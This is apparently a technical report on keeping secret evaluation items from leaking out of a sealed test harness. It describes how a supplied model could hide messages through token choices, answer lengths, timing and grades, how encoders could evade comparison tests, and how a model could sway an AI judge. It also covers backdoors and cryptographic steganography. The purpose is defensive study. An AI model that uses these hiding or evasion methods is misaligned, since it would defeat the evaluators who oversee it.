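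At 0.81 bits per token, a 300-token answer carries at most 243 bits. That is just enough for the 240-bit rewrite, but the 800-bit exact text would need about 990 tokens, nearly all of the 1,000 the harness allows. If the answer has to keep the low entropy of 0.26 bits per token that some chat models show, 300 tokens carry only 78 bits, too few for either version.

These figures assume that the model compresses the item almost perfectly inside its weights. The usual method, arithmetic coding, divides up a range of numbers much as Yan and Murawaki's method does, and one wrong bit can garble everything after it. Trained models have achieved 25 bits per answer, about a tenth of what the rewrite needs, and they did so by copying a short labelled key without compressing anything.

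### Lists agreed in advance

Naming a topic takes far fewer bits. If the model and the receiver share a list of 1,024 topics, the model can identify one by sending its number, which takes 10 bits. At 0.81 bits per token, that requires at least about 13 tokens, and a short code would need somewhat more to be reliable. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether an item concerns nerve agents, takes 1 bit.

A company could fill its list with complete questions, taken from published practice sets or written by its own models. Pointing to one of a million guesses takes 20 bits, even if each is a page long. The receiver would get the full text of any item the company had guessed exactly, and a near match might be almost as useful for training. The list needs an entry for "none of these", or the receiver will mistake a bad match for a good one.

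Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compare this kind of saving to the game of Twenty Questions, in which 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among about a million. In their experiment, a weak model worked on a problem and asked a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Depending on the benchmark, the weak model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. It did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Compared with those self-given answers, the strong model's ten bits changed the success rate by between −4 and +9 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the extra thinking. The weak model could also read the problem, whereas the receiver in a sealed evaluation can't. The experiment therefore adds little to the case for prearranged lists, which rests on counting possibilities.

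Even without exposing any question, repeated matches with entries about one method of making a pathogen would reveal the subject of the test.

### What each kind of release could reveal

The table applies these figures to the 500-item evaluation, assuming that the model sees each item alone. The ceilings apply to any encoder. The last column gives the closest behaviour that researchers have trained into a model, but none of those experiments extracted an unmarked test item.

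| What gets out | Ceiling in bits | What it could reveal | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | Whether the test has many items of one kind | Deliberate failure under chosen conditions, with no message (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Total correct | 9.0 | Roughly how many items have one feature | The same |
| Ten subject scores | 56.7 | Such a count within each subject | The same |
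| Right or wrong for each item | 500 | One yes-or-no fact about each item | The same |
| Right or wrong for each item, over ten model versions | 5,000 | The topic of each item, from a list of 1,024 | None known |
| Length of each answer | About 5,000, or 1,500 with eight lengths | One of eight topics for each item | Three average lengths, depending on the prompt (Yi and colleagues) |
| Full transcripts | About 2.5 million, or 150,000 with a two-group code | The topic and several details of each item, and perhaps a compressed paraphrase | About 18 bits of a labelled key in 32 tokens (Meier and colleagues), and about 25 bits per answer in later work (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues) |

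## Comparing the supplied model with its declared behavior

An evaluator who can't read the weights can still check whether the model behaves as its owner says it does. The usual method is *differential testing*, in which the evaluator gives two systems the same inputs and compares their outputs. Suppose a company's public chatbot answers chemistry questions in eight or nine sentences, apparently at random, while the model it brings to the enclave always writes nine when the question names a certain compound. Neither pattern looks odd by itself, but comparing them could reveal that the supplied model's answer length encodes information about the questions.

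### Three possible references

The evaluator needs something to compare the supplied model with. The tested party could declare the model's behaviour by pointing to a service that customers already use, a set of weights whose hash it has published, or a written description.

A deployed service is the easiest to reach, because the evaluator can query it through an ordinary account. But the queries go to the company's servers, so the evaluator can't send the secret items and has to use *decoy items*, which are similar questions that don't need to stay secret. If the service and the model in the enclave answer the decoys differently, the enclave isn't running what customers get, or is running it with different settings. If they answer alike, the evaluator has learned only that they behave alike on questions like the decoys.

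Committed weights allow a much stronger comparison. If the supplied file has the published hash, it will behave the same way as the committed model on every input, given the same software. If the hash differs, the harness can load both sets of weights and run them on the secret items, because neither the questions nor the answers have to leave the enclave. The hash can't show whether the committed weights already contained hidden behavior.

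*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. It adds that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights.

A written description is the weakest reference. If it states that the model refuses questions about nerve agents, the evaluator can catch a model that answers them. But no description specifies how often an answer should begin with "This" rather than "The", so most encoders wouldn't violate the description.

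### Comparing samples of answers

Two honest runs of the same model usually give different answers, because the sampler picks tokens at random. The evaluator therefore has to compare the range of answers each system tends to give. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples, one from each system, came from the same distribution.

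Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It does this for pairs of answers from A, for pairs from B, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each, and then computes

distance = average for A pairs + average for B pairs − 2 × average for mixed pairs.

If the systems are the same, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If B has a habit that A lacks, B's answers will resemble each other more than they resemble A's, and the distance will grow.

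With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each, and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as watermarking the output or storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that training an encoder into a model may leave traces on prompts unrelated to the encoder, but legitimate updates leave traces too.

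In these experiments, every answer from B came from the altered model. An encoder might act on only a few items, which is much harder to detect. The closest measurements come from work on companies that resell access to AI models and may answer some requests with a cheaper one without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted Gao's test and calibrated it to tolerate the different settings that honest providers use. It reports that this version never detected the substitution when 10 percent of 200 answers came from a substitute. A rival test also failed every time.

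*API-TAIL* proposes looking for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. For each token, the auditor computes the surprisal *s*, which is −ln of the probability that the claimed model gives the token, and subtracts the average surprisal *H* that the model expects at that position. Adding up the differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives a score for the whole answer:

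*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ variance of *s*).

An honest answer should usually score within a few units of zero. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature to remove any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. With 10 percent substitution and 200 requests, the method raised the alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

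In one of the other three it never did, and the substitute there was the previous release of the same model, at the same size, served on its developer's own platform. A subtle encoder would probably be at least as close to the honest model as an older release is, so this failure deserves more weight than the successes against unrelated models. A clumsy encoder, such as the odd-even token code with its misplaced capital letters, should be easier to detect.

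*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights to compute surprisal, but *KBF* (2026) needs only access to an official service. The auditor writes questions at the edge of the official model's knowledge, which it answers consistently but a cheaper model would often answer differently. In a test on 16 services, this method caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls. I doubt it would catch an encoder, though, because a little fine-tuning could add a code without changing the model's factual knowledge.

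### Checking tokens with a shared seed

A verifier with the weights and the seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked at each step, so it doesn't need to compare whole distributions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a method based on this idea.

Many inference programs pick a token by adding some random noise to every raw score and taking the highest total. For token *i*, the total is

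*t*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which gives the raw scores for every position in one pass, and adds the same noise. If the provider's token has the highest total, it scores 0. Otherwise its score is the gap between its total and the winner's, so a near miss counts for little and an implausible token counts for a lot.

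Rounding makes small mismatches unavoidable. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which running the same prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with greedy decoding produced 80 different outputs. But if the verifier feeds in the provider's own text at each step, an early difference no longer changes all the text after it, and more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

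The seed also makes the check harder to fool. A simpler check measures only how surprising the tokens are on average. The researchers defeated it by adjusting the temperature of the quantised model until its average matched the original's, but this adjustment barely affected Token-DiFR.

The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares *activations*, the thousands of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix to get a short list of numbers called a fingerprint, and the method measures the distance between the two fingerprints. It needed only 2 tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But it can't show that the model chose the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and hand over matching fingerprints.

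### A bound on leaks, and whom it binds

Rinberg and colleagues' system against weight theft uses the same kind of replay. It calculates the maximum leak by counting the tokens that the checking server would accept at each position as plausible results of rounding. If the server accepts *a* tokens at a position, a cheat can send at most log₂(*a*) bits there without being detected, and the limit for the whole answer is the sum over all positions.

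Rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2 percent of positions. If two tokens are plausible at each of those positions, a 300-token answer can carry about 6 bits, though the researchers call this a very simplified picture. The measured limit for Qwen3 30B is looser. It allows 0.5 percent of the starting capacity, which is about 25 bits per answer if that capacity is 17 bits per token.

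This is a strong defence against the theft of model weights. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, under heavy traffic, it would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. But test questions are much smaller than model weights. Twenty-five bits are more than enough to identify one of a million guesses prepared in advance, so the same limit still allows a serious leak of questions. The researchers do expect real attackers to leak much less than the limit allows.

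The paper is less clear about how often the system would wrongly flag an honest server. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to each token, the 150,000 tokens in the 500-item evaluation would produce up to 1,500 false alarms at the first rate and 15 at the second.

More importantly, the bound covers only tampering with the software that runs the model. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover a model whose *intended behaviour* is to leak, because the checking server uses the supplied weights as its reference and reproduces the encoder's choices. Activation fingerprints will match for the same reason, and a more exact replay will only make the match closer.

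Replay could expose an encoder if the reference were a different, honest set of weights. For example, the two-group token code sends one bit per token. The honest model's choice would fall into the required group only about half the time, so the encoder would have to choose a different token at about half the positions or more. Over 32 tokens, this would cause about 16 or more mismatches, whereas rounding would normally cause fewer than one. A single answer would be enough to show that the two models differ, but not that the supplied model was sending a message, since an honest update could cause just as many mismatches.

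### How many tests are enough

An encoder that acts only on certain items is harder to trigger than one that acts on every item, and the evaluator may never see it act unless they try enough inputs.

Let *p* be the fraction of inputs on which the model deviates from its reference. If the evaluator picks inputs independently, each one misses the deviation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all miss it with probability

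(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the supplied model deviates from its declared behavior on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the deviation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, the evaluator needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is just under 0.05, so *n* has to be about 3/*p*. A deviation on 1 percent of inputs therefore takes about 300 tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to data centers that might misreport their work. It calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching misreporting in 0.1 percent of records, however many records there are.

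The table applies this to encoders that act on different numbers of items in the 500-item evaluation. The last column assumes that the decoys aren't very convincing and the encoder treats only one in ten as a real item.

| Secret items that trigger the encoder | Fraction *p* | Decoys needed for 95% detection | Decoys needed if one in ten is convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24% | 11 | 124 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 186 | 1,871 |
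| 1 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 14,978 |

An encoder can lower its risk of detection by acting less often, but it has fewer chances to send anything. If 3,000 good decoys show no deviation, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the encoder would act on an average of one item in every two evaluations of this size.

These figures assume that the evaluator recognises every deviation it triggers. If it recognises only half of them, it needs twice as many decoys. Recognising a deviation in word choice may take ten or more answers per decoy, because the systems' answers can also differ by chance. False alarms also increase with the number of decoys. A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers would flag about 30 out of 3,000, and the evaluator would have to retest those before drawing any conclusion.

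### Decoys that pass for real items

The formula also assumes that the encoder treats decoys like real items. A model that can tell them apart can behave as declared on the decoys and use its code only on the real test items. Karvonen and colleagues warn that checks at temperature zero have the same problem, because a provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

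The tested party may not have to train the model to do this. One of the trained token encoders stopped working when asked to summarise a Wikipedia passage, so an evaluator who tried it only on that task could have found almost nothing to decode.

Public practice questions make poor decoys because the tested party can train the model to recognise them. It is much better to have the same people write more items than the test needs, then set some aside at random as decoys. Every item then has the same chance of becoming a decoy, so its wording cannot reveal which group it is in. The harness must also present both kinds in the same way, with the same instructions and in a random order. Rinberg and colleagues similarly require their system to keep private which answers it checks, since an attacker who could predict this would leak information through the unchecked ones.

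If the reference is a deployed service, every good decoy the evaluator sends it uses up an item that could have been in the test and shows the company what the remaining items look like. For questions about biological weapons, a decoy realistic enough to pass for a test question may be too dangerous to send out at all. Committed weights avoid these problems because the harness can compare the two models on all 500 secret items inside the enclave.

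### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also look for forced tokens without any reference by running the same item many times with different seeds and checking whether the output repeats.

Suppose an answer contains ten places where an honest model would choose between two words with equal probability. Two honest answers would agree in all ten places about once in 1,024 pairs. If an encoder puts 99 percent of the probability on the word it needs in each place, two of its answers would agree in all ten about 82 percent of the time, so a handful of runs would be enough to detect it.

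The comparison is less clear-cut for real models, because chat training leaves them with few open choices. If each of the ten places has an entropy of only 0.26 bits, as in some chat models, honest answers agree in all ten about 42 percent of the time. The evaluator could still tell 42 from 82 percent with a few dozen runs, but only if it knew that 42 percent was normal for this model. The tested party could say that its model's answers normally vary very little.

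No one seems to have published a test of this on a model with a trained encoder. Gao and colleagues tested a related version of their method that counts only answers that match word for word. It lost power quickly as answers got longer, and they point out that a small sample may contain no exact duplicates. A resampling test should therefore compare single tokens near the start of the answer, or the harness could read the probabilities directly.

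An encoder would look less repetitive if it used its first sampled word to choose which part of a message to send. An evaluator could counter this by comparing only answers that begin the same way. The test doesn't work under greedy decoding.

### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour in a model. The best-known result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

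One of their constructions uses *digital signatures*. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message in a practical amount of time, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find an input on which the two models differ, even with access to the weights.

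A searcher with the weights might still notice the signature-checking machinery. But for some simple networks with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues found backdoors that no efficient program can detect by examining the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers meet certain limits. Their altered networks are so close statistically to honest ones that even a searcher with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. Neither result covers the language models that companies deploy. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that covers a class of language models, but they consider its cryptographic tools far from practical.

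All these backdoors work only if somebody uses a secret to alter the input. The company's accomplice can do this in the loan example because he writes the application, but in a sealed evaluation the evaluator writes every input, so the tested party can't add a signature. The chance that an ordinary chemistry question contains a valid signature is negligible. The proofs depend on this, because the backdoor stays hidden from testers only if ordinary inputs practically never activate it.

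An encoder is useful only if ordinary test items activate it. If it acts on 5 percent of the items, about 5 percent of equally realistic decoys will activate it too, and the 3/*p* rule applies. The theorems about hidden triggers therefore do not imply that an encoder can escape testing, though they are a good reason not to rely on inspecting the weights.

The tested company might still find a way to plant a trigger. It could hide a signature in one of its public web pages, which a test item might then quote. It could also insist on its own system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before each question, and hide a signature there. That signature could switch on the encoder for the whole evaluation without affecting the public service. The evaluator would miss this if it tested the supplied model without the prompt, so it should run the decoys with exactly the same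 surrounding text as the real items.

### Messages that cryptography hides

Another theorem, proved by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn in 2002, concerns the output. If ordinary cryptography works, there is a way to hide messages in text that fools any given efficient detector. As Rinberg and colleagues restate the result, the detector flags text containing a hidden message hardly more often than it flags honest text. The hidden message can be nearly as long as the randomness in the text allows.

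In the basic method, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and a keyed function turns any text into a few bits that look random to anyone without the key. To send 10 bits, the sender keeps drawing answers from the honest model until one gives the right bits, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. The sender's chosen answer came from the honest model, so nothing about it is unusual.

This needs a sender that can draw fresh random answers and discard unsuitable ones. Weights in an enclave can't do that, because the harness runs the sampler and keeps what it draws. But the model could use the sampler's randomness. For example, it could write its first 30 tokens as it normally would, so that nearly every run begins differently. After that, it could favour tokens for which a keyed function of the answer so far gives the right bit of the message. The favoured tokens would then change from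 run to run, so the simple resampling test would find no repetition, but the receiver could still decode the message from the key and the transcript.

Building such a function into a language model's weights would be difficult, and training might never produce it. It may still be possible, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a shallow neural network can check some kinds of digital signature.

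Unlike an outside observer, the evaluator can get around this by having the harness repeatedly feed the model the same item and the same first 40 tokens of an answer, sampling only the next token. The favoured group then stays the same, and the next token comes from it nearly every time. Reading the probabilities would show this in one step. An evaluator with an honest reference model could compare the two models' probabilities and find places where one splits the probability between two words and the other puts almost all of it on one.

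In principle, this comparison can detect any encoder. If the supplied model gives every possible answer to every item the same probability as an honest model does, its answers carry exactly as much information about the items as the honest model's would. It can leak more through its answers only if some of those probabilities differ.

### An encoder in every copy

That argument fails if the reference also contains the encoder. A company that expects the evaluator to compare the supplied model with its public service can put the same weights in both. The hashes, tokens, activations and answer distributions will then all match.

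Asking more questions doesn't help if the supplied model and the reference both contain the same encoder, because the two are then identical. Gao and colleagues set their test to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time for identical systems, and that rate stays the same however many answers the evaluator collects. The 3/*p* rule also fails, because *p* measures differences from the reference and is zero here.

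If the company deployed the encoder everywhere, its main product would lose some quality, just as the trained token encoders scored lower on benchmarks. More of its staff might find out about the encoder. Customers and rival researchers could study the model for as long as they liked, and if someone worked out the code, any answer that a customer had published might reveal part of that customer's prompt. The company could reduce these risks by training the encoder to act only on text that looks like a test item, which ordinary users seldom write. A state that keeps its model secret would not face the risks that come from having customers.

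An older release might be a more trustworthy reference, especially if it predates any proposal for the evaluation. It could still contain an encoder, though, because an encoder needs no advance knowledge of the test. It would also differ from the current model in many ways unrelated to leaking questions.

The remaining tests, such as resampling, don't rely on a reference. The evaluator can also make several versions of an item that differ in a single detail, such as the name of a compound, and check whether the change affects things it shouldn't, like the length of the answer or its opening words. This could work even if every copy of the model has the encoder, but the evaluator has to guess which details the encoder leaks. Models without an encoder are also sensitive to small changes in wording, so a few odd results would be weak evidence of a leak.

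### What a mismatch proves

A repeatable mismatch proves that the supplied model, or the software running it, differs from the reference, but honest services often differ too. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published. Some were further from those weights than a different language model would have been.

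Karvonen and colleagues describe other cases. Some companies' versions of the model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An evaluator looking for hidden messages could easily have mistaken those characters for one.

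Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contains an encoder, and that an encoder would always cause a mismatch. If honest services fail the comparison 11 times in 31, as they did in 2024, a mismatch raises the chance of an encoder only to about 1 in 355. If honest models failed once in 10,000 comparisons, a mismatch would raise it to about 10 in 11. Attributing a mismatch therefore mostly means ruling out innocent causes.

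Rounding is becoming easier to rule out as the cause of a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common inference programs give bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, the software, the division of work among chips and the number of requests in each batch stay the same. The exceptions were some quantised models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes during a run, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the exact rounding of several Nvidia chips.

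Other researchers remove the variation itself. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes in which a model's results don't depend on how the program groups requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for matrix multiplications, which make up much of a model's computation. If the parties agree on such a set-up beforehand, the tested party can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

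Bugs and version changes are harder to identify. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines resellers that may have swapped the model. After finding a mismatch, the auditor compares the service with trusted copies of other models to identify the substitute, then estimates what share of requests the substitute answered. An evaluator could similarly test for innocent explanations by comparing the supplied model with the previous release, a quantised copy and the right model at the wrong temperature. If one of these reproduces the mismatch, an encoder becomes much less likely.

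If none of them does, the evaluator can check whether the mismatch depends on what the items are about. It could use half the decoys to look for a pattern, such as answers to hacking questions ending early, and the other half to see whether the pattern holds. A pattern that reliably reveals an item's subject is a leak, but it might be an accidental one caused by a bug, such as software mishandling chemical formulas or computer code. To show intent, the evaluator would probably need evidence from outside the enclave, such as training records or a witness.

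The evaluator doesn't have to prove intent to protect its items. The parties can agree beforehand that the harness will withhold the results if the supplied model fails the comparison. But the tested party would notice that the results were withheld, and could learn up to one bit from that. For example, it could train a model to fail the comparison when the test contains a certain kind of item.

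## Harness rules that limit what the model can influence

Comparison can miss an encoder, especially one in every copy of the model. The harness provides another defence because it controls what leaves the enclave and can limit how much the model influences that output. Security researchers worked out most of the necessary rules before large language models existed, while building systems that run untrusted programs on secret data.

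### One request at a time

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) considers how people can run a company's program on private data, such as emails or genetic records, without letting the company see the data. The company wrote the program and may also own the machine, so the program could leak the data to the operating system through its behaviour. A tested party that hosts the enclave is in the same position as the company.

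Ryoan runs the program in a sandbox inside an enclave. The program can use files and the network while it starts up, but it loses all contact with the operating system once it receives the secret data. It processes one request, such as an email, and returns its output. Ryoan then restores the program's memory from a copy saved before the request arrived, which is much faster than restarting the program. One virus scanner needed 24 seconds to load and about 0.12 seconds to scan an email.

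Without the reset, a spam filter could store a password from one email and leak it bit by bit through the time it took to process later ones.

Ryoan also fixes the size of the output, using a formula agreed in advance and based on the size of the input. It pads shorter outputs and cuts off longer ones, so someone watching the encrypted traffic learns nothing from its volume. Ryoan doesn't restrict the content of the output, because the output goes back to the person who owns the secret data. In a sealed evaluation, the harness also has to limit the content of any results the tested party sees.

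Hunt and colleagues mostly left running time out of their guarantees. A program in Ryoan can still signal by finishing early or late, but only once per request. If it can finish at only eight preset times, the signal carries at most 3 bits. Giving every request the same amount of time would remove the signal, but each request would then take as long as the slowest one. They left this for future work. They also warned that a program with access to random numbers could leak a different part of its input each time, so all of the data could eventually get out if the user kept submitting it.

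### Declared ranges and noise

*Ryoan* returns results to the data's owner, whereas *Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) deals with results that somebody else will read. In the paper's example, a shop lets an outside analyst run a program on its sales records. The program reads each customer's record separately and returns a number, and trusted code adds up the numbers. An evaluation works in much the same way if the model answers each item separately and the harness adds up the marks.

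A dishonest analyst could write a program that returns 1,000,000 for a certain customer and 0 for everyone else. The total would then reveal whether that customer is in the records. Airavat makes the analyst declare a range beforehand, such as 0 to 25 purchases. If the program returns 1,000,000, Airavat replaces it with a number inside the range, such as 12.5. It then adds enough random noise to the total to hide a change of 25.

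The amount of noise comes from a definition called *differential privacy*. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that are identical except for one record. A program *F* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*F*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*F*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, each result is nearly as likely with the record as without it, so the results reveal very little about the record. If one record can change a total by at most *b*, Airavat can meet this definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with scale *b*/ε.

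Airavat never releases text written by an untrusted program, because any word could be a code for secret information. An analyst can ask how many iPods a shop sold, and gets a number even if the program never mentions iPods, but can't ask for a list of everything sold. Airavat also gives no warning when a number falls outside the range the analyst declared, because the warning would itself leak information. As a result, an honest analyst who declares the wrong range gets bad results without being told why.

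### Attacks through time, memory and the budget

*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) showed how an analyst could get around such protections. One program in the paper returns zero for every record but pauses for a second when it finds a particular person. Although the total is always zero, the analyst can tell from the running time whether that person is in the database.

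Another program sets a shared variable when it finds the person, then returns 1 for every later record. One record can then change the total by thousands, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of 1. A model would be doing the same thing if it refused 173 later questions because of something it read in the first.

The third attack uses the *privacy budget*, a limit on how much information all the queries to a database may together reveal. When the program finds the person, it runs extra queries that use up some of the budget. The analyst then checks how much is left.

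All three attacks worked on PINQ, a system similar to Airavat. Airavat was safe from the budget attack because it calculated how much of the budget a query would use before the query started. It also stopped programs from sharing variables, but it marked the whole result as unsafe to release if a program tried to, so the analyst could learn something from whether a result was released. An evaluator who withholds the results after a failed comparison has the same problem.

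Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to stop these attacks. Fuzz gives the program a fixed amount of time for each record. It waits out any time left over, and if the program runs late, it stops the program and uses a default value chosen in advance. The default lies within the range of ordinary results, so a late record changes the total no more than any other record could, and the noise already hides a change of that size. Fuzz also clears the program's memory after each record, because leftover data could slow down the next one. Before the query runs, Fuzz calculates how much of the privacy budget it will use.

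The researchers tested five hostile queries. On an unprotected system, the running time of four of them differed by 1.2 to 1.6 seconds depending on whether the targeted person was in the data. On Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond for all five. Three honest queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long on Fuzz as on the original software, mostly because of the waiting.

These results assume that the attacker can communicate with the machine only over a network. A tested party that hosts the machine, as Google did in the pilot, could also measure the machine's power use, which Fuzz isn't designed to hide.

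### A leak in the trusted code

Fuzz controlled how long untrusted code spent on each record, but not how long its own code took to add up the results. In 2015, Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used this gap to reopen the timing channel (*On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*).

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a format called floating point. Numbers extremely close to zero need a special form of it, called *subnormal*, which many processors handle slowly. One Intel chip took 4 clock cycles to multiply two ordinary numbers and more than 200 if one was subnormal.

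The researchers wrote a query that returned zero for almost every row of a census database, but 10⁻³¹⁰ for a 59-year-old woman who earned more than $200,000. Her row was the 31st of a million, so once that number was in the running total, nearly a million further additions were slow. Over four runs each, the slowest query without her row took 50.336 seconds and the fastest with it took 50.488. The difference was easily large enough to detect over a network.

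Andrysco and colleagues fixed this with a library of arithmetic functions that take the same time whatever numbers they receive. Some of these functions are much slower than the processor's own instructions. Division took 381 cycles, compared with 7 to 15 for the processor's instruction.

A harness avoids this attack in its grading code if it adds up marks of 0 or 1, but not if it averages log-losses, because the model then affects the exact numbers that the trusted code adds. The supplier could also design the weights to produce subnormal numbers inside the model when it reads certain items. Andrysco and colleagues note that Nvidia's graphics chips have supported such numbers for several generations and that some operations on them can be slower, but they couldn't detect a difference in their own test on graphics chips. Nobody seems to have tried this with a language model.

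### The running example, rule by rule

These systems suggest several rules for a model evaluation. Suppose the 500 secret items are multiple-choice questions with four options. The model can write up to 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning before its answer, and the tested party hosts the machine. The table adds one rule at a time and keeps the earlier ones. The last column covers only answer lengths and the times they reveal.

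| Rule added | What the tested party receives | Ceiling from the results, in bits | Ceiling from lengths and times, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full transcripts | About 2.5 million | Already in the transcripts |
| Fixed answer format | One letter for each item | 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Trusted grading | Right or wrong for each item | 500 | About 5,000 |
| Padded lengths and times | Right or wrong for each item | 500 | 0 if the padding works perfectly |
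| No item-level release | Total correct | 9.0 | 0 |
| Coarse total | Total rounded to the nearest 25 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Single pass mark | Pass or fail | 1 | 0 |

The table leaves out memory resets, seeds chosen by the harness and limits on the number of runs, because they don't change the ceiling for a single run. A reset limits what the released bits can reveal about any one item. Seeds affect how reliably the receiver can read a signal, and a limit on the number of runs stops small leaks from adding up.

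### Answers and grading

With a *fixed answer format*, the model can reason freely inside the enclave, but the harness records only which of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most likely at the end. This stops the model from sending a message in its wording. It can still use the four letters as a code for four subjects, though many of its answers would then be wrong.

If "no answer" is a fifth possible result, the ceiling rises from 1,000 to 1,161 bits. The harness can avoid this by recording a default letter when an answer is missing, as Fuzz does with late results, and never reporting how often this happened. The rule fails if the format includes a field with many possible values, such as a ten-digit number, which can carry 33 bits per item.

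With *trusted grading*, the evaluator's code inside the enclave compares each of the model's answer letters with the answer key and outputs only whether it is correct. This hides which wrong option the model chose and halves the maximum leak to 500 bits.

Grading is harder to protect when the answers are free text. The harness might use another language model, a *judge*, to mark them. The tested model writes the text that the judge reads, so it could try to influence the mark, for example by stating that the evaluator has already approved the answer. If this works, the model can get a good mark without knowing the right answer, so it can use its marks to send information more reliably. The maximum amount it can leak stays the same as long as each answer gets only a pass or a fail.

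More detailed grades increase how much the total score can leak. If the judge gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, the sum has 4,501 possible values and can carry 12.1 bits, and a single item can change it by up to 9 points. Written comments are much worse, because the judge might quote the answer or the question. Airavat's ban on releasing text from untrusted programs should therefore also apply to text that a judge writes after reading the model's answer.

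The judge should not come from the tested party, which could train it to recognise the code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which one language model monitors and paraphrases the work of three others, and the monitor deliberately comes from a different vendor. Paraphrasing could also help if the tested party must see transcripts. It would disrupt a two-group token code by changing the words, but a model could still signal through the meaning, for example by how many reasons it gives or which example it chooses.

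To grade programming tests, the harness usually runs code that the model wrote after reading the secret question. That code could waste time, fill the memory or try to change the recorded marks. It needs its own sandbox with a fixed time limit, and only the mark should leave the sandbox.

### Lengths, times and memory

*Padding* hides the length of an answer from anyone who can see the encrypted traffic. Adding bytes to a file creates almost no overhead, but making every item take the same amount of time slows the test considerably. At 50 tokens per second, a model that answers one item at a time needs 50 minutes for 500 answers averaging 300 tokens. If every item gets the 20 seconds needed for 1,000 tokens, the test takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

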